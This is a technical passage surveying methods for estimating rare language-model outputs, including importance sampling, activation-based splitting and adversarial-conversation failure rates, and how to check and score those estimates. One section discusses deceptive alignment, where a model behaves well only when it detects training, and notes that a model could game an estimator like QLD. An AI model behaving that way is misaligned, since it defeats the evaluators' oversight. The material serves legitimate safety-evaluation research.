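Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers both draw queries from a tilted version of the original distribution p:

q(x) = p(x) × e^(s(x)/T) / Z

The tilt has the same form as the one Dorman and colleagues apply to outputs, and Z plays the same role. The score s(x) should be higher for queries that bring the model closer to the target token. A hit gets the importance weight p(x)/q(x), which equals Z × e^(−s(x)/T). The temperature T sets the strength of the tilt and is unrelated to the temperature used for sampling outputs. If one query scores 5 points higher than another, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 150 at T = 1, 22,000 at T = 0.5, and 2.7 at T = 5.

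Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent and tilts the distribution at each position separately. A token's score at a position is the average gradient of the target token's logit, which gives a linear estimate of how much the logit would rise if that token stood there. The average is taken over queries drawn from q, which depends on the scores, so the method works in rounds. It first draws 256 queries from p, averages their gradients, and tilts the token frequencies accordingly before drawing the next 256. It runs 256 rounds, smoothing the scores with a running average that gives recent rounds more weight.

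A hit's weight is the product, over all positions, of each token's original frequency divided by its tilted frequency. The final estimate averages the weighted hits from every round. It is unbiased even though q changes between rounds, because each round's q depends only on earlier rounds.

A low temperature can make these products very large. Suppose a token has a frequency of 0.001 at some position and a score 4 points above the others. Its tilted frequency is 5% at T = 1 and 75% at T = 0.5, where the other tokens become about four times rarer than they were before tilting. A hit that has one of those other tokens at each of ten such positions then gets a weight of about a million. Such hits will almost never be sampled, and without them the estimate will usually be too low.

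### Walking through the space of queries

ITGIS also misses interactions between tokens. If the target token's logit is high only when the last two tokens of the query match, no tilt of the separate positions can capture that. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) therefore uses the target token's logit itself, computed on the whole query, as the score. The tilted distribution no longer splits into positions, so nobody can draw from it directly. Instead, the method takes a long random walk through queries, much as Dorman and colleagues did with outputs:

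1. Pick a random position in the current query.
2. Compute the gradient of the target token's logit for every token that could stand there.
3. Draw a replacement token, with each token's original frequency multiplied by e^(gradient/T).
4. Run the model on the edited query and compute how much more probable it is under q than the current one, corrected for the gradient's habit of suggesting some edits more often than their reversals.
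5. Accept the edit if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.

Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel and discarded the first third of each. The 65,000 calls do not include the discarded steps.

The weights need Z, which is unknown. The average of e^(−logit/T) over queries from q equals 1/Z, so the walk itself supplies an estimate. Substituting it gives

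estimate = (sum of e^(−logit/T) over the hits) / (sum of e^(−logit/T) over all visited queries)

The published pseudocode inverts the weight, but the formulas in the text are correct. The walk can fail in two ways. The estimate is zero if the walk never reaches a hit, and it is 1, however rare the behavior is, if the walk finds the hits and stays there, because the numerator and denominator in this form are then equal. The walk must also keep visiting ordinary queries, and the temperature determines whether it does. Wu and Hilton report that their method of estimating Z hardly mattered in practice, because most of the error came from other steps.

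Wu and Hilton chose T separately for every model, distribution and method, trying nine values from 0.2 to 5 on 100 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. An evaluator could do the same, since plain sampling can measure probabilities that large. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 5, so no single value would have suited every case. They think tuning on rarer tokens would moderately improve the results.

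### Recombining activations

Unlike importance sampling, Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) does not need to find at least one input on which the model outputs the target token. It estimates how often the model's last internal activation vector, which a single matrix multiplication turns into the logits, would fall in the region where the target token has the largest logit.

The method runs the model on n ordinary queries and records one vector for each. It transforms the vectors so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then splits each vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. It treats a and b as independent, so it pairs every a with every b, which turns 65,000 real vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Its estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. For a given b, the values of a that produce the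 token form a single interval, so the method can sort the a values once and look up how many fall inside each interval, without building every synthetic vector.

Suppose the target token is the model's top prediction only when a and b both take unusual values, each of which occurs independently once in 10,000 queries. The probability is then 10⁻⁸, and 65,000 ordinary queries would almost certainly contain no hits. But they would contain about 6.6 unusual values of a and 6.6 of b, which combine to make about 43 synthetic hits. The relative error is about 55%, larger than 43 independent hits would give, because the estimate depends on only about 6.6 examples of each value.

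The gain depends on the split. If both parts contribute equally, the method needs about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p, which at p = 10⁻⁹ is roughly 32,000 instead of a billion. If one part alone decides the outcome, recombining them doesn't help. For the split, Wu and Hilton choose the direction of the shortest rescaled vector that makes the model output the target token. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, this is the most likely of the vectors that produce the token.

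QLD's weak point is its assumption of independence. Rescaling removes correlation, but two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, for example by taking extreme values at the same time. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but leveled off below that of the importance samplers, because more samples don't correct the error from assuming independence.

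### Which method came closest

The table shows the factor by which a typical estimate differed from the reference, averaged over the eight distributions. These factors are converted from the published squared errors of the logarithms. A simple baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The "one constant" column shows the error from using the same best-chosen number as the estimate for every target token.

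| Model | One constant | Normal fit | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 11 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 12 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 12 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, but not by a wide margin. On the four-layer model, the best method was still typically off by a factor of five, compared with 14 for a constant guess. The errors of ITGIS and QLD grew with model size, while those of MHIS did not. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models. On the four-layer model, MHIS did far better than ITGIS on the list of letters and words, where the answer depends on how the tokens fit together, but ITGIS did better on Spanish words.

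These figures make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the reference values of the other target tokens. The curve also replaced estimates of zero with a small positive number. An evaluator estimating an unknown probability would not have these reference values.

Later work has mostly made the walk faster. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, by Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, adds a quick gradient-based test that rejects poor edits before the model runs on them. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model, both the original walk and the faster one gave very inaccurate estimates, which tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that with 65,000 calls and probabilities near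 10⁻⁹, the walk rarely reaches a hit. If so, the steady accuracy of MHIS from one to four layers is weak evidence of its accuracy on much larger models, and a 16% reduction in running time would not fix the problem.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

Wu and Hilton (2025) still favored activation methods, although these did worse in their own tests, because of how they wanted to use the estimates. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* presents the estimation of low probabilities as an alternative to adversarial training, in which developers search for queries that make a model misbehave and train the model on them. If an estimate varies smoothly with the model's parameters, developers could train the model to make the estimate smaller.

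Training a model to lower an importance sampler's estimate is nearly the same as adversarial training, because the estimate comes from queries the sampler has found that trigger the behavior. Training against a method like QLD could reduce the probability of a behavior that nobody has managed to trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its query. Finding a query that gives one particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

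The worry behind this is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it sees signs of being in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* lists it among the problems that the technique might reduce. An evaluator would choose a query distribution that gives every possible deployment query some tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could never produce one by accident.

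Wu and Hilton did not try any such training. When an estimate relies on an assumption, training could lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. With QLD, a model could do this by making the two parts of its activations depend on each other in a way the method doesn't detect. Schwarzer and Niekum raise the same danger more generally, about training against any risk score.

### Splitting in activation space

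*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces the recombining step of QLD. Its method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), applies the product rule to the activation vectors. A vector's score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target token has the highest logit when the score reaches zero.

The method first fits a prior distribution to activations from ordinary queries. After the same kind of rescaling as in QLD, the prior models each coordinate with its own Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. Splitting then raises the level in adaptive steps, as described earlier, until it reaches zero.

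After each round of copying, the method moves every copy in a series of small steps. Each step combines a random change with a push toward vectors that are more likely under the prior. The method rejects any step that would take the vector below the current level. It accepts the others with a probability chosen so that the population keeps following the prior, restricted to vectors at or above that level.

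The push toward typical vectors keeps the copies from drifting into regions that no real query would produce, and the rising levels move the population toward the target token. In the tuning runs, removing the push about doubled the error, even with twice as many steps. The gradient comes from the prior, not the model, so the method avoids the full backward passes that Wu and Hilton's importance samplers require.

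The drawback is that the method estimates the probability under the prior. An ideal version of the splitting would be unbiased if the prior were exact, but the prior is inexact and the estimate depends heavily on the far tail, where data are scarcest. The chance of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻⁹ for a normal distribution and about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. Replacing the Student-t prior with a normal one raised the median tuning error about fivefold.

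The prior also treats the coordinates as independent, so GA-AMLS still relies on QLD's assumption, though the assumption is now explicit and can be replaced. The most visible failures were severe underestimates on the hexadecimal strings. The researchers traced these to the tails of the prior, so longer runs would not have helped.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, without the fitted correction curve, the ranking changed. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest target tokens, while QLD never collapsed but overestimated, most of all in the deepest tail. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, with more scatter from one target token to the next. It beat or tied every other method when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but lost to QLD when the scoring punished underestimates heavily. (How to choose between such scores is a matter for the next section.)

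The same paper cites 2026 work that calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without using samples. So far this method covers wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, but trained language models are much harder.

### Learning which queries fail

Evaluators usually care about outcomes quite different from single tokens at fixed frequencies. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling over queries to estimate the chance that a model gets a randomly drawn version of a school mathematics problem wrong. The versions come from nine word problems, with the names and numbers turned into blanks, which gives roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. The model answers each version K times and the most frequent answer counts, so when K is large a version's result is nearly fixed, even though the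 answers are sampled randomly.

The errors were concentrated on particular numbers. In one problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors occurred when the ratio in the question had 1 for cups of water, because the model then unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons. In another, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors (with low reasoning effort) involved the fraction 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

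Kim and colleagues exploit this with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to choose among steered models. Here, the proposal has a separate set of probabilities for each blank, initially equal for all values. After each batch, the method computes the weighted share of failures in which the blank had each value, and moves the blank's probabilities a tenth of the way toward those shares.

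After ten such rounds, they mix the proposal with the original distribution, which gets a share λ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. This caps the weights at 1/λ, as in the whole-output mixture described earlier. Each round changes the proposal by only a small step, so even if every failure had the same value in one blank, ten rounds would raise that value's probability only to about 65%.

Across the 17 combinations of model and problem, at the largest K and λ = 0.1, the median saving over plain sampling was about 4.6-fold, and some combinations saved almost nothing. The largest saving, 156-fold for Gemini on the problem with 35 × 43, was an outlier. The method saves the most when failures are concentrated. On one problem where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, with errors spread across many values, the proposal was no better than equal sampling. Voting helps because it removes one-off errors. In the 156-fold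 case, the saving was about 1-fold at K = 4 and 3-fold at K = 8.

These savings are a best case for several reasons. Kim and colleagues compared many batch sizes and reported the most efficient ones whose intervals had the right coverage, which they could check only because they had a near-exact reference. Every method sampled from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per version instead of generating new ones. And with only about 100,000 versions, an evaluator could run the model on all of them, which would measure the rate almost exactly in just those cases where a few versions fail every time. The method should be more useful for a template with billions of versions.

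It also needs to sample failures before it can adapt. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, a first batch of 5,000 versions has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the proposal doesn't change. ITGIS can start at a probability of 10⁻⁹ because it uses gradients to find helpful tokens before any sample produces the target output, but it needs access to the model's internals. The estimated failure rates were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the "five nines" of the title, a failure rate of 0.001%, remain a goal. In the range they cover, the estimates separate models that look alike on ordinary benchmarks. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%.

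### Whole responses through an ordinary interface

RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, requires only sending queries and reading the replies, without model internals, templates or labeled failures. It works for any behavior whose severity can be expressed as a number, such as the length of a response. The difficulty is the query distribution, because splitting requires small random changes to a query and there is no natural way to make such changes to text.

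Eshra and colleagues get around this by generating queries from random numbers. They draw 200 numbers from a normal distribution and use a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model (the space in which that model represents its tokens). The token nearest each point becomes part of the query. A small change in the numbers therefore changes only some of the tokens, and every query has a definite probability.

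The method begins with 200 queries. If at least 20 show the behavior, it reports their share and stops. Otherwise it extends the batch to 1,000 and sets a level that the most severe 10% reach. From these 100 queries it generates 900 new ones above that level by slightly changing the numbers. It keeps raising the level in this way until it reaches the threshold for the behavior.

One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, gives a response of 6,000 tokens or more. The intermediate levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the last batch reached 6,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 queries. If the queries at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would need about 140,000 queries to match it. Successive queries in a chain resemble each other, so the real saving is less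 than 38-fold.

The headline figure of 200 evaluations comes from plain sampling, not splitting. It applies to 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, where the behavior occurred at rates above 10% and the first 200 queries were enough to estimate it. The tests that used splitting took 1,900 to 3,700 queries, and the smallest probability they estimated was about 2 × 10⁻⁴. In each of four settings, Eshra and colleagues compared five splitting runs with plain sampling, and the averages fell within plain sampling's 95% intervals. They claim accuracy only for the range this comparison covers. They also warn that ties, such as several responses of exactly the same length, can bias the share at a level.

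The larger limitation is that the queries are strings of 40 tokens that no person would type, so the rates show how often a model runs on or repeats itself when it receives such strings. Phi-4-reasoning exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 of its queries. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the first batch sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimates for that model describe the model and its filter together.

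The estimate also depends on the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues report that changing it shifts estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest shift in their published results is about 59-fold. In that case, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token response from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B was 54.5% with the model's own embeddings and 0.93% with those of Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures are valid because they are for different query distributions.

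Estimates made with the same surrogate can still be used to compare models. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the rates of over-long responses ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open-weight models. Eshra and colleagues tested the two most recent models with a second surrogate, and their order stayed the same for both behaviors, though the gap in one case was too small to mean much. A test of two models is weak evidence that rankings hold when the surrogate changes.

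### Scoring closeness to failure with a safety classifier

Length gives a smooth scale from mild to severe, but harmfulness has no obvious equivalent. *SCARCE* builds a scale from the hidden state of a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, as it reads each response. The hidden state is the set of internal activations from which the classifier reaches its verdict. A "ruler" turns it into one number that should increase as the response gets closer to failure. The best ruler was the position along the direction in which the hidden states vary most. SCARCE then splits on this number as RARETRAP does on length, setting levels that about 10% of the current samples pass and using Markov chains to generate new samples.

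A high ruler score is not the same as a failure, so the method estimates the probability of a high score and corrects it:

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring responses that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score high. If high scores have a probability of 10⁻⁴, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.75, the corrected estimate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The correction requires labeled examples from the same distribution, including enough failures to measure recall, which are hard to collect when the evaluator can't find failures. The correction also doesn't transfer. On a second style of adversarial conversation, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a newly fitted one reduced it to 2.9%.

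The main test used Llama-3.1-8B as the target model and 40,320 labeled records from automated conversations, some of them adversarial. The mean relative error was 2.6% for overall failure rates down to roughly 10⁻⁴. However, the reference estimates had a relative uncertainty of 27.9%, so the test can't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%. When estimates match a reference much more closely than the reference's uncertainty, the two usually share some of their data or errors.

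Other choices in the test also favored the method. The ruler and its threshold were chosen from a sweep because they scored best against those same references, while the ruler that had worked well on an earlier image task was off by 57%. The labels came from the same classifier whose hidden states the ruler uses, so a separate judge might label some cases differently.

The tested behavior was not rare in itself either, since 5% to 25% of the adversarial conversations succeeded at a given turn. The researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of adversarial users, as low as one in 1,000, to get the overall rate. An evaluator willing to assume the same share could measure the success rate by plain sampling and multiply the two.

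The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the true probability of the level reached. At 95% confidence, 1/δ is 20. The guarantee holds even if the evaluator watches the estimate as it runs and uses it to decide when to stop.

This bound limits only overestimation. If the final estimate is 10⁻⁴, the evaluator can conclude that the true rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the guarantee would allow a true rate of 1%, so a developer cannot use it to show that a failure is rare. An appendix to the paper gets the direction wrong when it calls the reported probability a valid upper bound.

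Stopping early weakens it further. After three levels the running estimate is 10⁻³, but this estimates the chance of reaching the third level, not of failing. A lower limit on that chance gives no lower limit on the chance of failure, since responses might reach the third level without any going on to fail.

The guarantee also assumes that, at each level, the estimated share does not exceed the true share on average. The method always records 10%, so the true share above each threshold would have to average at least 10%. But the threshold comes from a finite sample, and the true share above it will fall slightly short about half the time. With 50,000 independent samples per level, the shortfall is typically around 1% of that share, which is small compared with a factor of 20. It could be much larger if the chains explore poorly. The researchers support the assumption with the close agreement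 in their experiments, but the noisy references limit that evidence. The guarantee also treats the precision and recall as exact, so any error in the labeled data carries over into the estimate.

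## Checking whether an estimate can be trusted

Every method described so far can return an estimate that looks precise but is wrong by a factor of ten or more. An evaluator should check the judge first, because the judge's mistakes also distort the reference estimates that the later checks rely on.

### The judge

Suppose a query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. Plain sampling then gives a hit rate of about 10⁻³, a hundred times too high, and 99 of every 100 hits are false alarms. In general,

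measured rate = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

More samples make this number more precise but don't bring it closer to p. The usual sign of this problem is that queries unrelated to the behavior, such as requests for recipes, give about the same hit rate as risky ones.

A person can correct the estimate by reading a random sample of hits. If they read 100 hits and confirm 20, the corrected estimate is the measured rate times 0.2. If they read 60 and confirm none, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of real hits, so a measured rate of 10⁻³ becomes a corrected rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵.

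A second judge can do part of the reading. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to label each output for two harmful behaviors and a stronger one to review the outputs the first had flagged. An output counted as a hit only if both agreed. The second judge adds little computation because it reads only the flagged outputs. If it wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, the false-alarm rate in the example drops from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, provided the two judges don't tend to make the same mistakes. Even then, half of the remaining hits would be false.

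Reading the outputs that the judge flagged can't reveal harmful outputs that it missed. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, these are too rare to find by reading ordinary outputs, but they are easier to find among outputs from a proposal that shows the behavior often. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge can't detect. The estimate also depends on the cutoff for counting an output as harmful, as it did when Liu and colleagues lowered their toxicity threshold.

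Weighted hits need the most careful audit. If a proposal shows the same behavior in 20% of its outputs, a real hit has a typical weight of 10⁻⁵/0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The other 80% are ordinary outputs, which make up nearly all of the target's outputs, so their weights average about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, that output counts as much as 25,000 real hits. About one in three runs of 500 samples contains such a false alarm, which raises the estimate from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.0025. The other runs give roughly the right answer, so the judge's error can easily go unnoticed.

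The evaluator should choose hits to read with probability proportional to their weights. Multiplying the original estimate by the share of these hits that the reader confirms gives the corrected estimate. The reader shouldn't see the weights, because it is tempting to call a hit with an inconveniently large weight a false alarm. A real hit has to stay in the estimate, however large its weight.

### Kinds of hit that the proposal misses

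Suppose a behavior takes two forms, with probabilities of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ under the target model, so p is 10⁻⁴. The proposal produces the first form in 20% of its outputs, with equal weights, but the second only once in a million. Each hit of the first form has a weight of 6 × 10⁻⁵/0.2 = 0.0003, and each hit of the second has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶ = 40. With 500 samples:

| | Runs without the second form | Runs with it |
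|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 1,999 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Typical estimate | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.08 |
| Effective sample size | about 100 | about 1 |

The estimator is unbiased because one run in 2,000 adds 0.08, which averages out to the missing 4 × 10⁻⁵ per run. But an evaluator who does one run will almost certainly report 6 × 10⁻⁵ with an apparent error of 9%. Even fifty runs have only a 2.5% chance of including one of the rare runs that add 0.08. Without one, the result here is 40% too low. If the missed form made up 99% of the behavior, the result would be a hundred times too low and would look just as reliable.

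If a tenth of the outputs come from the target model, no weight can exceed 10, so a single hit in a run of 500 adds at most 0.02 to the estimate. But the second form now appears only about five times per million outputs, so a run of 500 still misses it more than 99% of the time. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability would take about 600,000 samples.

A second, different proposal does much better if it produces the second form. Suppose it does so in 10% of its outputs and almost never produces the first form. The evaluator draws 250 outputs from each proposal and computes every weight using the average of the two proposals' probabilities. The run then contains about 50 hits of the first form and 25 of the second, and the estimate is close to 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 11%. Separate estimates from the two proposals would be 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, and that disagreement is a warning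 sign. Averaging them would give 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low. This approach requires someone to think of a proposal that covers the missing form.

Plain sampling needs no such guess. A sample of about 75,000 plain outputs has a 95% chance of including the second form. Examining the plain hits is more useful than counting them, because six hits and ten hits are hard to tell apart statistically, but a single hit of an unfamiliar kind can reveal a form the proposal misses. The evaluator can also compute the proposal's probability for each plain hit. If one has a weight of 40 when the proposal's own hits all have weights near 0.0003, the proposal is undersampling that kind of output.

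### What PosteriorBench found about coverage

PosteriorBench applies this last test on a large scale. For each of 20 real user queries, Xun and colleagues drew 50 million outputs of at most 50 tokens from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. They used simple text rules to mark seven behaviors, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or using an em dash. From these they built 21 tasks with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and for each task they set aside 250 of the target's own hits.

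They score a sampler with two Kullback–Leibler divergences, both of which ignore clean outputs:

- **Forward:** the average, over the target's hits, of ln(share of the target's hits / share of the sampler's hits). It is large when the sampler rarely produces outputs that are common among real hits, so it measures coverage.
- **Reverse:** the average, over the sampler's hits, of the inverted ratio's logarithm. It is large when the sampler's hits are ones the target would hardly ever write, so it measures realism.

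In the example with two forms, the forward divergence is 4.2 and the reverse only 0.5. Computing the reverse divergence also requires knowing p, and an evaluator who used the estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ instead would get zero, a perfect score. Even the forward divergence can mislead, because it is an average. The sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, which divides e raised to the forward divergence by the hit rate, gives about 340 samples here, but even 500 samples nearly always miss the second form.

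None of the methods they tested was both cheap and faithful to the target's hits. A high hit rate told them little about coverage, as one task shows, in which a hit is any review of *The Old Man and the Sea* that contains an em dash:

| Sampler | Hit rate | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on the target's own hits | 18% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Steered model | 19% | 10.3 | 10.7 |
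| Mixture of up to 16 instructions | 24% | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| Single instruction with the highest hit rate | 99% | 23.0 | 32.9 |

The last sampler is the target model with an added instruction to use dashes as section markers. Nearly all of its outputs are hits, but the target's own hits mostly use the dash in ordinary prose. An evaluator can often spot this mismatch by eye, because the sampler's hits all look alike.

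Steering, the approach of Angell and colleagues, reached the benchmark's minimum hit rate of 10% in every run on 12 of the 21 tasks and in no run on the other nine. Success depended more on the behavior than on its rarity, with steering always working for swearing and never for goblins. Across the benchmark, drawing each output under one of several instructions covered more of the target's hits than the best single instruction did, and was about as realistic. Blending the target back in at each token improved both coverage and realism for every method tested with it.

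Xun and colleagues also used the samplers to estimate p from 960 draws each. About 28% of the samplers that passed the hit-rate test needed fewer than 960 draws by the same rule, and these had a median error of only 7%. The rest mostly underestimated p, and the error grew with the number of draws they needed. The best prompting methods were off by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. Fine-tuning on real hits did best, with an average error of about fourfold after about four million model runs per task. But the median training set at that budget held about 1,200 hits, and counting them would have given p to within about 3%, which is more accurate than the sampler trained on them.

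The benchmark uses short outputs and simple rules, and every method did worse on longer outputs with the two judged behaviors. Most evaluators can't measure coverage this way because it requires collecting hits from the target itself, which they are trying to avoid. They can still measure it for a more common behavior of the same type and see whether their proposal passes.

### Repeated runs and zero estimates

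The next check is to repeat the whole procedure at least ten times with fresh samples and look at the spread of the estimates. Each repeat includes any step that trains or tunes a proposal, because an unlucky training run can also cause error.

The share of runs that estimate zero is worth reporting separately. If an unbiased method gives zero in a share z of its runs, the other runs must average p/(1 − z), which is far above the true probability p when z is large. In the toxic-story test by Liu and colleagues, splitting with random groups gave zero in 91% of runs, and the remaining runs averaged about 20 times the reference. This version also had the highest reported effective sample size of any method (4,085), but that can't be the effective sample size of its hits, because only about 14 of its 14,336 outputs (0.1%) were hits.

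The best summary of repeated runs is their average, including the runs that gave zero. Dropping the zeros makes the result too high, and the median can be zero. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. For the best grouping in the same test, 40 runs gave an average of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 25% of the average.

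Repeated runs can agree closely and still be wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* ran two methods five times on each of 264 target tokens: GA-AMLS, which splits in activation space, and quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which recombines activations. Runs of GA-AMLS on the same token typically differed by 26% or less, but its errors across tokens had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, or factors of 5 to more than 1,000. The main source of these errors, an imperfect prior over activations, was the same in every run.

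### Comparing with plain sampling where that is possible

The evaluator should test a method on queries where plain sampling gives at least a hundred hits, because a method that fails on common behavior is unlikely to work on rare behavior. Such tests also catch programming errors. The same paper found one in the public code for QLD, where a wrongly set tolerance rejected valid solutions. Correcting the tolerance improved QLD's results.

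For rarer behavior, the evaluator can pool queries. Suppose importance sampling estimates an average probability of 10⁻⁵ across 200 queries. Drawing 10,000 plain outputs for each query should produce about 20 hits in total. If it produces 60, the estimates are about three times too low on average. Leaving queries with no plain hits out of the total would introduce the same bias as in the comparison by Angell and colleagues.

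A method that agrees with plain sampling at high probabilities may still be inaccurate at low ones. On the two-layer model, QLD was clearly more accurate than GA-AMLS for tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, under a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. For the rarest tokens, near 10⁻⁹, GA-AMLS was clearly more accurate. An evaluator who had tested only the more common tokens would have picked the wrong method for the rare ones. Evaluators should therefore report the lowest probability at which the method agreed with plain sampling.

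### Errors in the reference estimate

The reference estimate also has sampling error. Ten hits in 10,000 outputs leave a nearly fourfold range of plausible values for the true probability. Wu and Hilton's reference estimates have a relative error of about 50% at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷.

Noise in the reference makes a good method look worse than it is. When the errors are small and independent, their squares add up:

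(observed difference)² ≈ (method's error)² + (reference's error)²

If a method typically differs from a reference by 35%, and the reference has a relative error of 32%, the method's own error is only about 14%. An observed difference well below the reference's error is suspicious, as in the test of *SCARCE*.

Choosing test cases by their reference value adds a bias. Wu and Hilton's benchmark includes only tokens with a reference probability of at least 10⁻⁹, which requires at least five hits. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has a 7% chance of getting that many, and if it does, its reference probability is at least twice the true value.

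*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated its comparison after removing tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 reference hits. GA-AMLS's advantage under the symmetric loss then disappeared in some cases, especially on the two-layer model, so the paper doesn't claim that GA-AMLS always performs best. More reference samples can't fix errors in the judge. If the same judge marks the outputs for both the method and the reference, their estimates can match and both be wrong.

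### How to score errors in each direction

Comparing methods requires a single number for how wrong an estimate p̂ is when the true value is p. Three suitable measures depend mainly on the ratio of p̂ to p. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because an error at 10⁻⁵ would outweigh every error at 10⁻⁹.

The squared log error is (log₁₀(p̂/p))². It treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate alike.

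The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

and it penalizes underestimates more. For an estimate ten times too high, p/p̂ is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. For one ten times too low, it is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70.

The Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces, makes the asymmetry adjustable:

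p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The integral runs from the true value to the estimate, adding up the distance from the truth with more weight where t is small. A larger α therefore penalizes underestimates more. The factor in front cancels the effect of scale, so a tenfold error is penalized about the same at every rarity, and a positive γ gives extra weight to the rarest cases. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With ε and γ at zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally.

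| Loss | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPB, α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito (SPB, α = 2) | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.8 |
| SPB, α = 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 | 100 |

The first and third losses are infinite for a zero estimate. Wu and Hilton removed the zeros by fitting a curve to their reference values. Angell and colleagues replaced any estimate below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶, so the penalty for a zero depends on an arbitrary floor. SPB also has a floor, but it is explicit. With the paper's settings and a true probability of 10⁻⁷, a zero estimate gives a loss of about 330 at α = 1.5 and about 300,000 at α = 2, so a few zeros can determine the average.

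### Why the ranking of two methods reverses

The paper scored QLD and GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where lower is better:

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

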